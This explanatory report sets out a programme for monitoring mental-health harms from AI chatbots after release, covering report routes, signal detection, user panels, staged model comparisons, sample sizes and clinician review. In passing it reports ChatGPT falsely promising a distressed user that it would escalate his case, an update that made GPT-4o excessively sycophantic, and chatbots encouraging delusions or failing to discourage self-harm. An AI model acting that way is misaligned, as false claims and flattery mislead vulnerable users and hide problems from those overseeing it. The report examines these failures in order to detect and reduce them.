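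The most common mistake is to define harm as whatever the existing software detects, which has mostly meant suicide and self-harm. OpenAI added psychosis, mania and emotional reliance to its standard safety tests only in October 2025 (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025).

### Fix the denominator

A count of events means little without a defined group of people who could have had them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) recommend in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* starting with a question that specifies the people at risk, what exposes them, the event and the period. For example, a deployer might ask how many adults who started using its assistant in January enter a psychiatric hospital within six months.

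Their worked example shows how badly raw counts can mislead. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The count rose more than five-thousandfold, from 2 for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two entries produced nearly all of the apparent increase in harms, and one of them was a statistic OpenAI had published on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

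Mengesha and colleagues also estimated exposure. They estimated that there were 4 million American conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, of which 2.4 million had bad replies, and 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million had bad replies. The number with bad replies therefore rose by two-thirds, while the share fell from 60 to 33 per cent. The direction of these changes may be right, but the levels are probably too high because the estimates rely on results from deliberately difficult tests. OpenAI states that error rates on those tests do not represent ordinary conversations.

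A deployer can calculate the rate of serious events per user or per week of use. Suppose a million people use an assistant for an average of four weeks each, and 200 of them have a serious event within six months of starting. After a new feature is added, a million people use the assistant for an average of eight weeks, and 300 have a serious event within six months. The rate per million users rises from 200 to 300, but the rate per million weeks of use falls from 50 to 37.5. If longer use is itself harmful, the weekly rate will obscure the harm. A deployer should publish both rates and base its decisions on the rate per user over a fixed period. It should keep counting people after they stop using the assistant, because a rate based on "active users" leaves out anyone who became too ill to continue.

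### Open a route for reports

Users and the people around them report different problems. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, 95 from users and 90 from other people, mostly relatives and partners. The non-users mentioned isolation more often than users did, by 54 percentage points, and loss of insight more often by 38 points. People who are losing touch with reality may not recognise it, although relatives may also write mainly about the most severe cases. But 12 of the 13 accounts about under-18s came from the young people themselves, so a reporting route open only to parents would have missed nearly all of them.

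A deployer therefore needs a report button inside the conversation and a public form that works without an account. Reports from relatives raise a privacy problem, but staff can accept a report from Owen's sister without telling her anything from his conversations. The form should ask when the problem began, and the software should attach the model version to any report made in the app. Only 86 of the 185 accounts gave a date of onset, which makes it hard to link the rest to a particular model.

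Clinicians are the third source, but many will have nothing to report unless they ask their patients about chatbots. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* gives them a structure for asking why the patient uses AI, how attached they are to it and how it affects their daily life. Clinicians may also need information from the deployer. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, Grando and Solomonides (2026) describe an invented patient, Nico, whose care team recommends a chatbot when he leaves hospital. He gets worse, the chatbot's monitoring triggers no alert, and when his family raises concerns, the team cannot see what the chatbot recorded. A therapy product should be able to share its records with the treating clinician if the patient agrees.

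Reporting can fail when the assistant invents a route for it. After nearly a month of delusions that ChatGPT had encouraged, Allan Brooks told it that OpenAI needed to know. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation for internal review. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcript. An assistant should give the user a working link and never claim to have filed a report itself. Staff should regularly test the whole route with invented cases. Alerts to families need the same testing. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported a failure of these alerts.

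Some cases will never be reported. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, describes a 29-year-old woman who told a chatbot, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. Finding someone like her requires checking private conversations. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) supports surveillance after release but warns that logging conversations about mental health has serious privacy drawbacks. A deployer can reduce these drawbacks by telling users plainly what it scans for, limiting the scan to serious risks, restricting who can read a flagged conversation and deleting it after a stated period.

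A deployer that finds someone at risk has to act, but blocking the person is a poor default. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that when the mental health chatbot Clare R detected a safety concern, it directed people to crisis services and stopped them from using it further. Blocking prevents another bad reply, but it could also cut someone off from the only place where they have talked about their suicidal thoughts.

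### Look for signals in the reports

Drug regulators use signal detection to search large collections of reports for a product and an event that appear together unusually often. CIOMS's *Draft report for Public Consultation* (2025) charts the growth of one such collection, VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of adverse events from medicines and vaccines. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of one product's reports that mention an event with the share for other products. It is useful because it can be calculated without knowing how many people used each product.

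Comparing the shares of reports that mention a harm can produce a signal even when the number of those reports has not changed. Suppose a deployer receives 4,000 reports about an old model, of which 60 (1.5 per cent) mention delusions. Its successor, used by as many people for as long, receives 2,000 reports, of which 60 (3 per cent) mention delusions. The ratio is 2, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for a signal, but only because the new model drew fewer complaints about everything else. A signal should prompt staff to read the 60 reports, but it is weak evidence of how often delusions occur.

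The method has further problems with chat assistants. Patients usually know which drug they took, but a user may not know which model replied. News coverage can also prompt a wave of reports about old events, and several outlets may cover the same case. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching records for 2025 in another database, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

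Even a real cluster can have several explanations. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, harm most often began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. It also introduced memory across conversations that month, and more people were using chatbots. Because these explanations all applied at once, no number of reports could separate them.

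### Recruit a panel

A panel is a group of users who agree to answer questionnaires at intervals, for example when they join and after 4, 8 and 12 weeks. They would complete the PHQ-9, a depression scale, and a list of negative effects with added questions about the assistant's replies. Mondai's *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being* recommends monitoring social connectedness and emotional dependence on AI as well, which the PHQ-9 does not measure.

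The deployer of a general assistant should invite a random sample of new users. Inviting only people who mention their mental health would miss those whose problems develop during other uses. The users should be new so that their baseline scores are taken before the assistant could have affected them.

Some people will find the questions intrusive, and frequent questions about mood may upset a few of them. Asking for consent and letting people skip questions will partly address this. The deployer can also measure the problem by surveying a random subset of the panel only at the start and at 12 weeks. If that group fares better than the people who answer every four weeks, the frequent questionnaires are causing some of the harm.

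A person may answer on the PHQ-9 that they think about self-harm nearly every day. The deployer could avoid having to respond to such answers by using the PHQ-8, which omits that question, but it would then know less about one of the most serious risks. It would be better to have an independent research team, with clinicians on call, run the panel and read the answers within a stated time. The consent form should explain when nobody will be reading them. The team can also keep individual answers from the deployer. Running the panel outside the product may reduce the risk that using the PHQ-9 causes a general assistant to be classed as a medical device, but the deployer should check this with the regulator first.

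The people at greatest risk may be the least likely to join the panel. Someone in a manic episode probably won't fill in a questionnaire, and someone who believes the company is spying on them is unlikely to enrol. Asking members at the start for permission to check their hospital records would let the programme follow those who later become too ill to answer. The panel would still miss people who never join, so it cannot replace the report route or the checks on conversations.

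### Compare models by staged release

Software companies often give a new version to a small group of users first and compare it with the old one, a practice called a canary release. A deployer can use the same machinery to find out whether a new model makes more people deteriorate:

1. Recruit the panel and take baseline scores before the release.
2. Randomly assign people, rather than single conversations, to the old or the new model, and keep them on it for the full 12 weeks.
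3. Compare everyone in the group to which they were assigned, including people who stopped using the assistant.

Few companies will delay a release for 12 weeks. A general assistant's deployer could instead run a short canary release to look for dangerous replies, then give the new model to everyone except a random group that keeps the old one. With 100 million users, a group of 13,600 would be about one user in 7,000. But everyone else would be exposed to the new model while the deployer waits for the result. A therapy product serves people who are already unwell, so its maker has a stronger reason to delay the release.

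Random assignment is the best-supported part of the programme, since trials have already assigned thousands of people to different assistants for several weeks. Using staged release, also called canary release, to measure deterioration is new. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on canary releases mostly concerns engagement and system performance, and that there is little formal work on how well the method transfers to models whose data keep changing. Engagement would be a particularly bad substitute for safety, because people may prefer a sycophantic assistant. People in either group may also use another company's assistant, which would reduce the measured difference between the groups.

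Staged release compares two models, so if both harm the same number of people, the comparison will show no difference. To learn whether a particular feature causes harm, the deployer can randomly limit it. It might switch off memory across conversations for half the panel, or suggest stopping after an hour. With four groups, it could have tested both of the changes that ChatGPT underwent in April 2025:

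| | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **New model** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing the rows would give the effect of the new model, and comparing the columns would give the effect of memory.

Some users will object to being part of an experiment. Companies already test product changes on their users, usually to see which version people use more. Panel members would at least have agreed to take part and would know the test concerns their health. The deployer should never assign anyone to a version it already believes is more dangerous.

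### How many people the panel needs

Suppose 6 per cent of people deteriorate with the old model, and the deployer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 7 per cent. Using the same formula as for guided and unguided programmes, the number of completed follow-ups in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ (0.07 − 0.06)²,

or about 9,530. If 30 per cent of members are lost, the deployer must recruit about 13,600 people per group, or 27,200 in all.

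| Rise to detect | Completed follow-ups per group | Recruits per group if 30% are lost |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration from 6% to 6.5% | 36,800 | 52,600 |
| Deterioration from 6% to 7% | 9,530 | 13,600 |
| Deterioration from 6% to 8% | 2,550 | 3,640 |
| Deterioration from 6% to 9% | 1,210 | 1,720 |
| Serious events from 1 to 2 per 1,000 people | 23,500 | 33,600 |

If one in 100 people invited joins, recruiting 27,200 people takes 2.7 million invitations. The maker of a large general assistant can send that many, but the maker of a therapy app with 5,000 users cannot. Even if the app's maker randomised every user and 70 per cent answered, the smallest rise it could expect to detect would be from 6 to about 8.5 per cent. Makers of small products could pool their results, provided they use the same scale, threshold and follow-up dates.

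The 6 per cent figure comes from trials of unguided depression programmes, and nobody knows the rate among users of a general assistant. If that rate is 3 per cent, detecting a rise to 4 per cent takes about 5,300 completed follow-ups per group. The deployer should recalculate the required sample size once the first results arrive.

Recruiting more people does not correct the bias that arises when those who drop out are more likely to have deteriorated. Suppose 30 per cent of people don't return the last questionnaire. Among those who do, 6 per cent have deteriorated with either model. Among those who don't, 6 per cent have deteriorated with the old model and 10 per cent with the new one. The true rates are then 6 and 7.2 per cent, but the returned questionnaires show no difference.

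To detect this, the research team could phone a random sample of the missing participants. With 400 answers from each group, the team would expect to find a difference of 4 percentage points, give or take 3.7. It should collect phone numbers at enrolment, because people who have deleted the app will not see messages in it.

### Check results before the end

Staff will want to look at the results before 12 weeks are up, and each look adds to the chance of a false alarm. If two models are equally safe and staff run an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level ten times as the data arrive, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 per cent. Sequential testing uses stricter limits to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix uses it to continuously monitor new software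 versions that are first released to a small share of users, and to stop a faulty release automatically.

The simplest version divides the 5 per cent equally among the planned looks. With four looks, this would need about 42 per cent more people. Other designs require very strong evidence at the early looks and need only a few per cent more people in total.

Netflix can detect a software fault almost immediately, but a person's depression may take weeks to worsen. By the time the first 12-week scores arrive, nearly all users may already have the new model. Sequential testing is therefore most useful for problems that appear quickly, such as dangerous replies to suicidal users. It also limits false alarms only for the outcomes included in its calculations, so the deployer should name one main outcome beforehand and treat the others as leads to investigate.

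An early result below the limit is not evidence of safety, because only a very large effect could have crossed the limit that early. In the suicide prevention trial, the increase in self-harm became statistically significant only in the final analysis.

### Have clinicians judge serious cases

Two clinicians should independently read each serious case and rate how likely it is that the assistant contributed, and a third should settle disagreements. As far as the transcript allows, the clinicians should not know which model the person used. Their ratings will help the deployer decide what to fix first.

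Clinicians will often disagree. Morrin and colleagues had raters assess short written accounts and measured their agreement using kappa, a statistic on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.74 on whether the person had been admitted to hospital, 0.52 on whether they had delusions, and 0.35 on whether this was a new mental illness. Clinicians working with OpenAI could read the assistant's replies, but still agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. Reviewers should therefore have the full transcript and, where possible, speak to the person. The deployer should publish how often reviewers agree.

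The programme also needs enough reviewers. If it receives 500 serious reports a month and two clinicians each spend 45 minutes on every report, the reviews take 750 hours a month and require about six full-time staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to review. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that clinicians could read every message in ordinary use and suggest using software to select the highest-risk conversations.

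Company lawyers may object that a written rating of "probably related" will end up in court. That risk is real, and legal protection against it varies by country. American device rules let a manufacturer state that a report is not an admission that its device caused the harm, but the deployer of a general assistant may have no equivalent protection. Reviewers can limit the risk by separating facts from opinions and recording other possible causes. If they avoided written judgements altogether, engineers would lack the information they need to prevent further cases.

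### Decide what will trigger action

A deployer that chooses its thresholds after seeing the results will be tempted to choose ones that require no action. The thresholds below are judgements, and a deployer could reasonably choose others.

| What the deployer finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Clinicians rate one death or life-threatening event as probably related | Tests the current model on the same conversation within two working days, and corrects it or switches off the feature if the fault recurs |
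| Staff can reproduce a dangerous reply, but nobody is known to have been hurt | Corrects it before the next release |
| The reporting ratio for an event reaches 2, with at least three reports | Reads every report within a week |
| Deterioration with the new model crosses the sequential limit | Stops the release and returns users to the old model |
| The final comparison cannot rule out a rise of one percentage point | Keeps the comparison group and recruits more people |

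The last rule matters because a small panel will usually find no significant difference. If 6 per cent of people deteriorate in both groups, a panel with 9,530 people in each group has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, so it can rule out a one-point rise. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin is 2.1 points, and a model that made an extra 2 per cent of users worse could be judged safe.

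The programme should name the person who can stop a release, and that person's pay should not depend on growth. That person also needs to plan how to withdraw a model. Some users become attached to a particular version, so removing it overnight could distress them even if its replacement is safer.

### Publish the results

A report should state how many people joined, how many completed each questionnaire, what happened to a sample of those who left, and how many deteriorated in each group. It should give the main result even if the new model did no better. The deployer can protect privacy by combining categories that contain only a few people.

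The report should also define each figure. OpenAI defines its disputed 0.15 per cent as the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gives separate figures for possible signs of psychosis or mania (0.07 per cent) and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (also 0.15 per cent). Some users appear in more than one group, so adding the three figures would count those users more than once.

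OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change as its methods do. A deployer can keep its figures comparable by applying the old and new methods to the same conversations for one period and publishing both results. The deployer should also give absolute rates as well as percentage reductions. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent, but readers cannot tell from that percentage alone how many unsatisfactory replies remain.

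### Therapy products and general assistants

A single programme would be too intrusive for most users of a general assistant and too weak for people who rely on a product for treatment. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, the FDA's advisers wanted a clinician available to identify adverse events and respond to emergencies, even for therapy products sold without a prescription. Nobody could provide that for every user of a general assistant.

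| Part of the programme | Therapy product | General assistant | What the choice rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom scores | Every user, as part of the service | A random panel run by an outside team | Judgement |
| People who stop | Staff contact every user who agreed to it | The outside team contacts panel members | Evidence that missing scores can hide deterioration; judgement on whom to contact |
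| New models | Compare before full release | Hold back a random group during release | Strong evidence for randomisation; judgement on timing |
| Flagged conversations | A clinician reads each one | Software responds first, and clinicians read the most serious and a random sample | Evidence that most alerts are false when risk is rare |
| Someone at immediate risk | A clinician telephones | Help inside the conversation, with a person available where possible | Judgement, as evidence on which response works is thin |

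The choice of column should depend on how people use an assistant, not only on how it is marketed. RAPS reports that the American Psychological Association has urged the FDA to consider how people use these technologies as well as what their makers intend. If a large share of a general assistant's users come to rely on it for treatment, its deployer should offer those users the monitoring in the therapy column, with their consent.

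### What others propose and what companies do

Published proposals call for monitoring assistants after release, but differ on who should do it. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* assigns most of the monitoring to the deployer, with standardised event reporting and regular audits for problems that appear as models change. Products that reach more people might also have independent oversight. In the paper's hypothetical example, a wellness assistant with over a million monthly users aged 13 to 25 would face the strictest requirements.

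Others would move more of the work outside the company. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register of adverse events and an independent fund, possibly with industry money, to pay for large enough trials. *An Echo Chamber of One* suggests adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, and points out that only regulators can make surveillance compulsory. A policy brief from Stanford researchers recommends independent evaluators and separate legal categories for therapy products and general models. A related submission from Stanford HAI would also require developers to give outsiders technical access to the models the public uses.

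A public register would be the easiest of these to start, and it would help people who don't trust the deployer. But like any collection of reports, it would lack a denominator, so it couldn't show how common harm is. Outside testers can find dangerous replies without knowing whether users get worse. Independent trials would be the best way to find that out, but only the deployer can randomise a new model among its own users. The most practical division of work is for the deployer to assign the models and an outside team to hold the scores and publish the results.

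Companies currently focus mostly on conversations. OpenAI estimates how many contain signs of a crisis, tests its models on difficult examples and asks clinicians to rate the replies. In May 2026 it added "safety summaries", short notes that carry information about a serious risk into later conversations. The company keeps these notes for a limited time, according to its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). In its internal tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and 52 per cent in cases of harm to others.

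The summaries address risk that builds up gradually, but they cover only self-harm and harm to others, so Owen's delusions about his neighbours might not trigger one. They also scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which means some contain mistakes. A mistake about suicidal intent could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations, so users should be able to see and challenge their summaries unless there is a strong safety reason against it.

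Makers of therapy products have gone further in some respects, with clinicians reading alerts in Spring Health's pilot and psychologists auditing Ash's conversations. But neither followed users for months to see whether they got worse. Regulation has not yet filled the gap in the United States, where the FDA had authorised no mental health chatbot by November 2026, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office. OpenAI already has a very large pool of users and control over which model each of them receives, the two things that are hardest for an outside researcher to get. If it added a panel of consenting users, it could find out whether the improvements in ChatGPT's replies have made any difference to the people reading them.
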